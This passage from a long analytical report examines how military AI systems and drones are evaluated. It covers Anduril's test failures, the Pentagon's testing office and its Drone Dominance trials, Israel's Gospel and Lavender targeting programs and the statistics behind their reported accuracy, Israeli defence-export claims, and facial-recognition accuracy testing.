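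The British defence ministry told Reuters that another Ukrainian user, the navy, had recently received Altius drones for use in the Black Sea and had "expressed their satisfaction with them". Both accounts may be accurate, since the navy got its drones later, perhaps in a newer version, and jamming may be weaker over open water than over the front line. But the ministry that relayed this praise had also ordered the drones, and Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment because the effectiveness of weapons is a state secret. The same secrecy keeps outsiders from checking Luckey's claim.

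The American tests are better documented. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet (about 2.4 kilometres) into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters reported both crashes from an Air Force test summary but could not determine how many Altius flights had failed overall. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril attributed that crash to a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

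Lattice, Anduril's software for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, also failed. During a Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. An automatic stop is a reliability failure, but a designer may have intended it as a safety measure, since a stopped boat is usually less dangerous than one that continues with the wrong orders. A stopped boat may still endanger other vessels, and in a battle it would be an easy target.

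*Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classed the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems. That label is too broad, because a faulty rotor would bring down a drone with no AI in it, and the public does not know what caused the two crashes at Eglin. The boats are a clearer case of autonomous software failing at its own task.

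### Three governments bought more

Orders continued. In March 2025 the UK announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send Altius drones to Ukraine. Taiwan's army received 131 Anduril drones that year, and Luckey travelled there in August to deliver the first batch of Altius drones. The army declined to tell Reuters how the drones performed. On the day of the Air Force demonstration in November, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million.

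That coincidence is weak evidence about the buyer, though DroneXL treated it as a scandal. Officials prepare such an award over months and could hardly have taken that day's crash into account. The award was also part of a contract for "testing, training and supportability", so some of the money may pay for finding faults. A more important question is what the Pentagon knew about the SSU's experience a year earlier, and neither the Pentagon nor Anduril has answered it publicly.

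Taiwan's purchase relied most heavily on evidence from elsewhere. In a Chinese attack, Taiwan would face heavy jamming over sea and mountains, and China is a major producer of drones and electronics. The SSU's lost radio links and the Ukrainian navy's satisfaction would both have been relevant to Taiwan if it could get the flight records behind them.

### Anduril's reply

Anduril did not deny the test failures. Prior called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and the company published an essay arguing that engineers learn what to fix from failure. According to Chomsky's summary of the essay in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and the company says "we do fail … a lot". In one Altius trial, checks revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The team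 stopped the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later. Another software fault forced several drone boats to be towed to shore, and engineers repaired it before testing resumed.

This is a good defence of testing, because a company learns more by pushing a drone until it breaks than by repeating an easy flight, and a crash at Eglin is far better than a crash on a mission. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Semafor that the bad press was a reaction to the company's disruption of an industry. That may explain some of the coverage, but not the SSU's decision to stop using Altius.

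The reply also does little to support the sales claim. Calling Altius "battle-ready" was premature if the drone is still at the stage where frequent failure is normal and useful. If it is ready, buyers should expect Anduril to be able to state its failure rate.

The company instead gave flight hours. Prior said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results. Flight hours are a poor measure of an attack drone's success, because a four-hour flight adds the same amount to the total whether the drone hits a ship or loses its link. For Ghost X, Anduril reported more than 1,200 hours with 13 Army units. One brigade flew nearly 400 sorties and, by the company's account, performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing side than units without Ghost X. That comparison may show only that adding a reconnaissance drone helps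 a unit. Major Geoffrey Carmichael, a spokesman for the Army division concerned, gave Reuters a more useful assessment, saying that the drone performed strongly in cold, in heat and at altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold.

Anduril said that early in the war, many drones in Ukraine had hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent because of jamming. It did not say what rate its own drones had then or have now.

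### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to obtain such numbers without depending on the manufacturer. The office advises the defense secretary on operational testing and on live-fire testing, which uses real munitions to test weapons and vehicles. Test agencies within the Army, Navy and Air Force conduct most of the trials. For the largest programmes, DOT&E approves the test plans and gives Congress its own judgment of the results before full production begins. It therefore has less stake in a weapon's success than the Army's Patriot office had in 1991.

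In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Hegseth said it had redundant and non-essential functions. The order did not change the office's legal duties or stop the services from testing. But fewer people now have to cover a list of programmes that includes more and more software, which must be re-examined whenever it changes.

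In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote that the department needs significant and sustained investment in test facilities, including the means to imitate enemy systems that use AI. Quade wanted testers to keep using rigorous statistics to get the most information from few trials, and to check computer simulations continuously against physical tests. The office also plans to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use AI systems. These measurements matter for software that proposes targets, because a tired officer who approves every proposal does not make the system safer.

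DOT&E wants to work with manufacturers to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early, and to use data from a product's first operational deployments in its evaluations. A drone that logs its own software version, signal strength and target choices would leave a much better combat record than the Patriots of 1991, which had no built-in recorder.

Quade also proposed "more extreme measures" to reduce or eliminate the separation between the manufacturer's tests, the engineers' development tests and the users' operational tests. Combining them saves time and avoids flying the same test twice. But manufacturers choose the conditions for their own tests, so their flights should not count equally with those an independent tester designed. Keeping the two kinds of flight separate requires skilled staff. In the introduction, Quade calls for a highly expert workforce and affirms the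 office's independence, but does not mention the staff cut.

### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent the military leadership a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, published it as a memorandum. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He added that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

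Hegseth did not define alignment. In AI research, the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers and users intend. A targeting program that learned to maximise approved strikes, for example, would be poorly aligned with a commander who wanted only lawful ones. In that sentence, Hegseth did not tell anyone to ignore such faults, but he did decide which risk should take priority when the two conflict, before anyone had measured either for a particular product.

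Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and other policies that slow experimentation. This could mean that testing is itself a blocker, or that the department should remove whatever slows testing down. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by law. It cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes, but a small AI tool may fall outside those laws, leaving its testing entirely dependent on internal rules.

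The memorandum also requires officials to report each month how quickly projects deploy AI and how long each development cycle takes. They must also develop measures of use and of effect on missions, and future funding will depend largely on those measures. Hegseth did not require a monthly figure for errors. A project manager who has to report speed every month but reliability only when someone asks will probably pay more attention to speed.

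The department also wants to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. This would make a combat record almost useless as evidence about a language model, because a model that performed well in one operation might be replaced before the next, and its results would then describe a version no longer in use. Hegseth described American "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of war as an advantage. Like Ukraine's strike footage, such data can help train a model but do not prove that it works.

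### How the Drone Dominance trials score vendors

The Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's largest purchase of small attack drones, begins with trials. It will spend $1.1 billion over four phases, each with a competition called a Gauntlet. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate that the program aimed to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028 and to test them against stronger jamming in each phase.

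About 25 companies took part in the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March 2026. Military operators got two hours of training on each drone, then attacked fixed targets up to about 10 kilometres away in open country and about two kilometres away in a mock town. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* explains that officials combined the results of the two missions, the operators' ratings and each company's estimated production capacity into a score from 0 to 100. Eleven companies won orders, and those that ranked higher received larger orders.

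The Shrike 10 Fiber won with 99.3 points. The British company Skycutter entered it, and its Ukrainian partner SkyFall builds Shrike drones for the front in very large numbers. The drone trails a thin optical cable, so radio jamming cannot cut its link to the pilot. Its strong trial result matched its strong combat record, but this was not true of every entrant. One company scored 70.3 even though more than 10,000 of its Nightmare drones had gone to Ukraine, and the Ukrainian maker General Cherry won no order. Anduril did not compete.

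Officials called the ranking a "snapshot" of how the invited companies performed in particular missions and "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). They added that a high-performance drone could score below a weaker one that was easier to fly.

That makes sense for choosing equipment, but the score does not measure reliability. Because it includes factory capacity and soldiers' preferences, it can rank a drone above one that hits more often. Small differences in the score also had large effects. Six companies finished between 70 and 72.9 points, and two of them, 2.8 points apart, received orders that differed by 400 drones. Weather and differences between operators also added noise to the results, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, so a repeat of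 the trial might well have ranked those six differently.

In the same article, Travis Metz, the programme's manager, said that operators' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measurement. Soldiers may be good at noticing whatever makes a drone trustworthy, or a bad first flight may have lowered all their later ratings. Either way, most of them were judging a drone that was new to them, with no enemy trying to bring it down.

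### The second Gauntlet

The second competition was much closer to a proper reliability test. According to S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), companies first flew their own drones at a qualifying event, bringing at least 20 each to expend. A long-range drone had to cover 10 kilometres. A close-combat drone had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room amid city-like radio interference. The best performers then received an order for 120 drones and had to deliver all of them on time or drop out.

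Military pilots flew the delivered drones in the final event, in scenarios the companies did not know in detail beforehand. This arrangement prevents a company from winning with a few hand-built prototypes and its own expert pilot. The drones had to operate under jamming, without satellite navigation, in bad weather and at night.

Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that pilots flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models, an average of about 81 each. That is enough for a useful estimate. If a model succeeded in 65 of 81 attempts, the exact 95 percent interval would be about 70 to 88 percent. The HX-2's 14 deployments in the Donbas gave an interval of 13 to 65 percent. The Pentagon therefore probably has, or could easily calculate, better figures than most buyers have seen for drones of this kind. But officials announced the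 results mainly as rankings, without hit rates for each model.

They announced that all 11 models in the long-range event had reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet. Reliability very likely improved, but the two figures may not count the same thing. If a model only had to reach 15 kilometres once, the standard is low, because even a very poor drone would almost certainly do so at least once in about 80 flights.

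The trials test only some aspects of safety. Companies had to show stable flight, and live warheads needed either a waiver or approval from a military safety board, a requirement that protects the soldiers who handle them. The mission requirements list people, vehicles and buildings as targets but do not include distinguishing civilians from soldiers. When a pilot steers the drone all the way, the pilot makes that distinction. If the drone guides itself to a chosen target, a trial with civilian cars nearby would show whether it stays on the right vehicle.

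The winners have begun to use their results much as companies use a combat record. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports that Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Bumblebee, came first in the long-range event and announced that its systems had "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions". The Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros, which came first in close combat. A foreign ministry impressed by Perennial's statement should ask for the number of flights and hits, which in this case somebody other than the seller has counted.

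### Maven and the war with Iran

While the first Gauntlet was under way, the United States used its own one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. On 28 February 2026, it fired the LUCAS, a $35,000 drone copied from the Iranian Shahed-136, at targets in Iran. Senator Roger Wicker cited this first use at a hearing on the drone industry on 5 March, and DroneXL (2026) soon wrote about "what LUCAS demonstrated in combat". The article gave no number of launches or hits. At that point, the combat use had shown only that the United States could launch the drone at Iran, and a buyer would want to know considerably more.

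Decision-support software can acquire a reputation in the same way. The Maven Smart System combines images and other data from many sensors to help military staff find and choose targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that image recognition developed under Project Maven had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. This confirms that American forces used the software in real operations, but a count of strikes does not show how often the software identified objects correctly or how many it missed.

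The Pentagon plans to give language models a larger role in this work. Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's January memorandum, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) If a company or an official cites the war with Iran as proof that such a system is ready, the number of targets processed per day would show how fast it is. Showing that it is reliable would require taking a sample of its proposals, including those that officers rejected, and investigating what was actually at each location.

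### The case for speed

Supporters of faster purchases have a serious argument. West and Metz told the Senate that small attack drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine and that equipment American forces have relied on for decades is vulnerable to them. If a war comes before the purchasing process is complete, soldiers without such drones, or without a defence against them, will die. Senator Jeanne Shaheen thought even the Pentagon's six-month interval between Gauntlets was too long, because Ukrainian producers had described revising their drones every two weeks. On this view, even a perfect test is wasted if the drone is out of date by the time it ends.

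Anduril similarly argues that "an 85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today is infinitely better than a perfect one that comes too late.

The case for fielding a drone early can be strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a drone that always worked would save ten soldiers a month, and one that works 85 percent of the time would save 8.5. If the army waits a year for a version that works 95 percent of the time, it loses 102 soldiers whom the earlier drone would have saved, and afterwards saves only one more a month. Making up the loss would take eight and a half years. If engineers can improve the first drone while soldiers are using it, as Anduril did with Ghost, the army would gain nothing by waiting.

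But if the drone works only 15 percent of the time, the upper end of the range that Anduril gave for many drones under early Russian jamming, it saves only 1.5 soldiers a month. Waiting a year would then mean 18 more deaths, which the better version would make up for in a little over two months. Fielding the bad drone could be worse than this if crews expose themselves to launch it or rely on it instead of artillery. The case for speed therefore depends on knowing roughly how good the drone is, and the seller's claims are a poor source for that.

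The case for speed is also strongest for a country already at war, such as Ukraine, which loses people every day that a useful weapon is late. Taiwan and the United States are buying partly for wars that may never happen, but they cannot know how long they have, and a visible stock of drones may help deter an attack.

Testing did not hold up the drones in the first Gauntlet. The trials took only a few weeks, so skipping them would have saved no more time than that. The schedule called for the companies to deliver all 22,320 drones on order within four and a half months, but by 25 August, more than five months after the trials, they had delivered 13,440. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China.

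A short trial can also show whether a drone usually works, which the case for speed depends on. In 20 independent flights, a drone that works 15 percent of the time has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding ten times or more, while one that works 85 percent of the time will almost always do so. Each company had to bring 20 drones to the June qualifier. Twenty flights would not reveal a rare fault like the one in the Patriot's clock, but under realistic jamming they could have exposed the weakness that Ukrainian soldiers found in the first Ghosts.

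## Israel's military AI and the companies that sell on its war record

Software that proposes targets is harder to test than a drone, and Israel has used it in Gaza on a scale not seen in earlier wars. The two best-known programs are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people.

Neither program appears to be for sale, although critics and admirers often mention both together with Israel's arms exports. According to the Washington Post, Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), considered hiring a company such as Palantir but then built its own software. Israeli companies sell other products, such as drones, robots and rifle sights, and the industry has long recruited engineers from elite intelligence units. Lavender's results in Gaza are no evidence of how well a company's product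 works, even if a skilled engineer who worked on Lavender built it.

### Gospel

Gospel draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms, the Post reports. They search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military objects. One scans thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each suggested target, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank, a list of places the military can strike.

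Gospel's main advantage is speed. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) quotes an estimate by Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and its associated programs could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times as fast. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, claimed that the number of new targets in Gaza rose from 50 a year before Gospel to 100 a day with it, or about 730 times as many. Neither figure measures what share of the suggested targets was correct.

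Israel first used Gospel in combat in 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza. About 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck came from the program, Brumfiel reports. An American research group, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, later found a gap in the training data. It had many examples of targets but none of objects that analysts had examined and rejected, because the IDF had not kept those examples. A program trained this way can learn what rocket launchers have in common, but not how to tell one from a harmless object that resembles it.

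The IDF may have fixed this fault since, but nobody could have discovered it from the number of targets struck. The IDF was already using the war as publicity. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice-president for policy, told the Post that the senior commanders wanted to talk only about "the world's first AI war".

### Lavender

Most public knowledge of the Lavender scoring system comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Washington Post later described the same system from its own sources.

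The program starts with data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looks for features they share, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. It then searches for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives nearly every one of them a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. The list peaked at about 37,000 people, the officers told +972. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their homes.

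Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a program built on the same technology, uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers label the known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, so the program has no examples of confirmed civilians to learn from. This makes it hard to distinguish a militant from, for example, a militant's brother, who talks to many of the same people. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had acquired a phone that once belonged to a Hamas member.

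War also changes what the features indicate. Moving house often may be unusual in peacetime, but the fighting has repeatedly displaced much of Gaza's population, and people lose their phones or give them to relatives. A score based on such behavior could become less accurate as the war went on, even if nobody changed the software.

### What the 90 percent figure measured

About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged 90 percent of the results correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the program. The commonly quoted 10 percent error rate comes from this check.

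A random sample is the right method, and better than anything most drone sellers have offered. The sample was also large enough. If the results were correct for 270 of 300 people, the exact 95 percent interval, calculated as for the HX-2, would be about 86 to 93 percent.

The definition of a correct result is a bigger problem. The staff checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which both governed Gaza and fought Israel. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff used the same loose definition in their check, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

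The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. In an invented example, a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 percent of them wrongly. Lowering it adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, 30 percent of them wrongly. Now 7,100 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 19 percent, are marked wrongly, but anyone relying on the original sample would still believe the error rate was 10 percent.

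For the same reason, 10 percent of 37,000 is not a sound estimate of how many people Lavender marked wrongly. It is an even worse estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list.

Even a perfectly accurate list would not have made the strikes safe for bystanders. +972's sources said the army usually attacked the marked men at home, often with unguided bombs. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies this and says it assesses the expected civilian harm separately for every strike. If the sources are right, more civilians may have died because of the rules for using the list than because of errors in it.

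B. nevertheless said of the program, "It has proven itself," and trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. It is reasonable to worry about a grieving soldier's judgment, but that worry does not make the 90 percent figure stronger evidence for the program.

### The human check and the IDF's denial

The IDF rejects the central claims. In its own account (IDF 2024, updated October 2026), it calls Lavender a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. Its rules require an analyst to examine each case independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result. A commander decides whether to strike. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

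That last denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at the IDF's Unit 8200. Human Rights Watch reports that the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch cannot be certain that the tool was Lavender, but the denial was wrong unless the IDF had stopped using the tool by then.

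The dispute over human review is harder to settle. B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure that it was a man. That check can reveal that a woman is using a phone, but not that a militant has given it to his son. The Post's sources said that vetting suggestions from Gospel and Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. They also said that at the start of the war the army went from requiring two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction to requiring one, and that some soldiers attacked without any. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

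The sources also disagree about timing. One officer told +972 that the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two of the war, although the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks in. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia of the British defence institute RUSI cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

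One analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, the roughly 300 soldiers who, according to the Post, worked in the target centre early in the war would each have needed about ten 12-hour shifts, doing nothing else. A proper review was therefore possible, but perhaps not at the pace that B. says his superiors demanded.

The number of suggestions that analysts rejected would be better evidence of what they did than the IDF's rules, which set out what they should do. The IDF's public account doesn't include that number. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and analysts rejected one in a hundred, their review missed at least nine-tenths of the errors. According to Sylvia, +972 also reported that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If so, it gave up its best chance of learning whom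 it had killed.

### From the battlefield to a foreign contract

Rubin interviewed executives whose companies sell abroad for *Israeli military tech start-ups cash in on two years of war*. One of these companies, Kela, opened in 2024 with staff who had served as reservists in the war. They had seen drones lose their signal to jamming in places like Lebanon, so they built prototypes controlled through an optical cable, as the Shrike 10 Fiber is. Kela quickly sent these to soldiers at the front and offered them to foreign armies. Its president, Hamutal Meridor, called the process "iteration under fire".

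This is a good way to find out what soldiers need, but each new prototype starts without a combat record. The link between battlefield use and foreign contracts is also weaker than it may look. In 2025 Kela formed a partnership with Neros, the American company that later won the close-combat event in the Pentagon's second Gauntlet. Neros, not Kela, had the $17 million deal with the US Marines and the experience in Ukraine.

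Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a rifle sight with software that analyses the image and helps a soldier detect and hit targets, including small drones in flight. Grey Dynamics' *Israeli Military AI* reports that soldiers have used the sights in Gaza and the West Bank. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, told Rubin that the technology was crucial early in the war, when Israel sent in reservists who had not trained for years. In 2025 the company signed a $13 million contract with the US Army.

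Mor says the sight saves the lives of soldiers and uninvolved civilians by making gunfire more accurate. This is plausible for bystanders, since fewer bullets go astray. But greater accuracy also makes a soldier more likely to kill a civilian mistaken for a fighter.

But a buyer has little need to rely on Smart Shooter's combat claim. Soldiers can fire at moving targets with and without the sight, and an independent tester can compare the scores within days. Use in Gaza would add evidence of how the sight performs in dust, under rough handling and with frightened reservists, which a range test might miss. The value of the contract shows that the US Army wanted the product, but not whether range tests or combat use persuaded it.

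Robotican makes remote-controlled robots. Its chief executive, Hagai Balshai, told Rubin that his employees used them while on reserve duty to search booby-trapped buildings and detect gas. After an Iranian missile hit an Israeli hospital in June 2025, he fitted the robots with heat sensors to look for survivors, and Israeli special forces then adopted the sensors. Balshai says deals are increasing rapidly, but Spain paused its contract and other Western European customers asked for discretion.

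Employees who use their own product in combat notice faults they would miss in an office, and they can repair them quickly. But they have a stake in the company and may know how to avoid the robot's weaknesses, so they are not independent judges. A foreign army should ask how the robots performed for units with no connection to Robotican, though it may not know whom to ask if other customers have bought in secret.

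### Record exports

Israel's defence ministry cites the war to explain sales across the whole industry. Its *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025) put the contracts signed in 2024 at $14.8 billion, and the defence minister, Israel Katz, called the record "a direct result" of military successes in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran. The ministry's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026) put the 2025 total at $19.2 billion and attributed it partly to the "combat-proven performance of Israeli systems".

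The ministry breaks down both totals by product. The approximate dollar values below follow from its rounded percentages.

| Product type | 2024 share | 2025 share | 2024 value | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 48% | 29% | $7.1bn | $5.6bn |
| Observation and optronics (electronic optical equipment) | 6% | 22% | $0.9bn | $4.2bn |
| Radar and electronic warfare | 8% | 11% | $1.2bn | $2.1bn |
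| Manned aircraft and avionics | 8% | 11% | $1.2bn | $2.1bn |
| Command and communications | 2% | 7% | $0.3bn | $1.3bn |
| Weapon stations and launchers | 2% | 6% | $0.3bn | $1.2bn |
| Drones | 1% | 4% | $0.1bn | $0.8bn |
| Satellites and space | 8% | 3% | $1.2bn | $0.6bn |
| Vehicles | 9% | 2% | $1.3bn | $0.4bn |
| Intelligence, information and cyber | 4% | 2% | $0.6bn | $0.4bn |
| Maritime | 1% | 2% | $0.1bn | $0.4bn |
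| Ammunition and armaments | 3% | 1% | $0.4bn | $0.2bn |

The ministry has no category for AI, which may be part of a missile, a camera or a command system. The figures therefore cannot show how much military AI Israel sells, or how much of it sold because of the war in Gaza.

They also fit the ministry's explanation less well than the totals suggest. Air defence contracts fell by about $1.5 billion in 2025, the year Israel had to defend itself against Iranian missiles. Drones made up around a quarter of all contracts in 2022, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023). Those drone contracts were worth about $3.1 billion, so drone sales were far higher before the war than in either 2024 or 2025. A few very large contracts could explain such swings, since deals worth at least $100 million each made up more than half of the value in both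 years.

Exports were growing well before October 2023. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) lists $5.8 billion for 2015, $8.6 billion for 2020 and $12.5 billion for 2022. Contracts rose by 43 percent in 2017 and 34 percent in 2021, both larger increases than the 30 percent of 2025. (The ministry says that exports quadrupled in a decade, but its own figures give a factor of 3.3.)

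Officials named other causes too. The ministry's director general, Amir Baram, credited a reform that cut regulation and opened new markets. Yair Kulas, the head of its export directorate, said many countries had increased their defence budgets. TPS-IL, an Israeli news agency, linked the surge in demand to Europe's response to Russia's war in Ukraine. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Amid Record-Breaking Defense Exports* (2026) also attributes part of the 2025 record to Germany's expansion of an existing deal for Arrow 3, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles.

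Israel may also have lost some sales because of the war. Germany partly suspended arms transfers to Israel, and some European governments restricted Israeli exports. Contracts with European countries fell from about $8 billion in 2024 to $6.9 billion in 2025, though the timing of a few large deals could also explain the drop. Sales totals show only the net result of all these influences. To find out what combat use contributed, a researcher would need to compare similar products that had and had not been used in combat, or read the documents in which buyers explained their choices.

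### The laboratory argument

Many critics of Israel accept the ministry's explanation and condemn what it describes. They argue that Israel uses the occupied Palestinian territories as a laboratory, testing weapons and methods of control on Palestinians before exporting them. The Israeli political scientist Neve Gordon is among the scholars associated with this argument. In *The Location of Palestine in Global Counterinsurgencies*, Khalili (2010) traces the laboratory to British rule in the 1930s, long before Israel had an arms industry.

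The journalist Antony Loewenstein popularized the argument in his book *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023). In Jewish Currents' *Debating the “Palestine Laboratory”* (2025), he estimated that 125 to 140 countries had bought Israeli weapons, surveillance technology or training over the past 50 or 60 years. He thinks many governments also admire Israel's ability to avoid punishment for how it treats Palestinians, a claim that does not depend on whether the products work.

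Rhys Machold, who teaches international relations at the University of Glasgow, argues that critics who use the laboratory metaphor can end up repeating the industry's advertising. He first examined the idea in *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (2018). In *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (Jewish Currents, 2025), he argues that stories of Israeli ingenuity hide the country's dependence on American weapons, money and political protection. Unit 8200, for example, relied on Microsoft's cloud service to store and process surveillance data. The bombs that killed the Hezbollah leader Hasan Nasrallah were American and, in Machold's account, unguided.

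Machold also points to exports that the laboratory argument cannot explain. In the 1970s and 1980s Israel sold the Arava aircraft to Central American governments, although by his account the Israeli military did not want it because its quality was too poor. He asked Loewenstein "Where are their laboratories?" about Germany and Italy, which export more arms than Israel but have not fought a comparable war for decades.

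Helsing, a German company, can use Ukraine's war to develop and advertise a drone, which suggests that an exporter does not need a war of its own. Machold's examples still show that a country can sell many weapons without a combat record, so it is harder to attribute Israel's export growth to the war in Gaza. But they do not show that combat use has no commercial value. A product that depends on American parts can also benefit from its combat record, because buyers care whether the sight or drone works, not where its chips come from.

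The companies argue that soldiers needed the products and that the war forced engineers to work quickly. Kela's response to jamming and Robotican's heat sensors support this, since the need came before the product in both cases. Balshai told Rubin that he wished the war had never happened, but that it had made his company "part of something global". Loewenstein could agree with nearly all of this. He and the companies differ mainly on whether it is acceptable to profit from technology that an occupying army has used on people who could not refuse, which performance data cannot settle.

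Gaza and the West Bank have been a "laboratory" in the sense that soldiers used products there that companies then sold abroad. But an experiment also requires recording failures. Before 2021, the IDF did not keep records of the targets its analysts rejected, and according to +972's sources, it later stopped checking the results of some strikes. Critics who say that Israel "perfects" its technology on Palestinians may therefore overstate how much the technology improves through this use.

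Israel's war record also includes the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas broke through one of the most closely watched borders in the world. Two former senior commanders told the Post that Unit 8200's focus on AI was a significant reason the attack came as a surprise. Loewenstein said the attack showed, in some ways, the fallacy of the laboratory. The ministry's announcements of record sales mention 7 October only as the start of the war.

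The ministry has a financial reason to present the record favourably. Baram said in 2026 that Israel's budget for building up its forces "relies heavily" on export partnerships. This gives Israel's defence establishment the same conflict of interest as Ukraine's government, though it does not show that the prospect of sales influenced how the army fought in Gaza.

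## Facial recognition: from Gaza, the West Bank and Ukraine to police forces

Lavender does not appear to be for sale, but the facial recognition software that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza came from Corsight, a private Israeli company that also supplies police forces. Another Israeli company, AnyVision, supplied facial recognition for crossings between Israel and the West Bank. The American company Clearview AI gave Ukraine free access to its software in 2022 and sells the same service to agencies in the United States.

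Software finds a face in live video, and a neural network converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. The network has learned from many photographs to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person. The software then scores how similar the new template is to that of each person on a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police or army are looking for. If the highest score reaches a chosen threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

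Whoever sets the threshold for a match chooses between more false alerts and more missed matches. Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested Corsight's software on footage of about 4,000 walks past police cameras, using a watchlist of 180,000 images. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that at a threshold of 45, the software recognised 94 percent of the people it should have, but produced 48 false alerts when those people were not on the list. At 63, it recognised 83 percent and produced no false alerts. False alerts also increase roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, because each passer-by is compared with more strangers.

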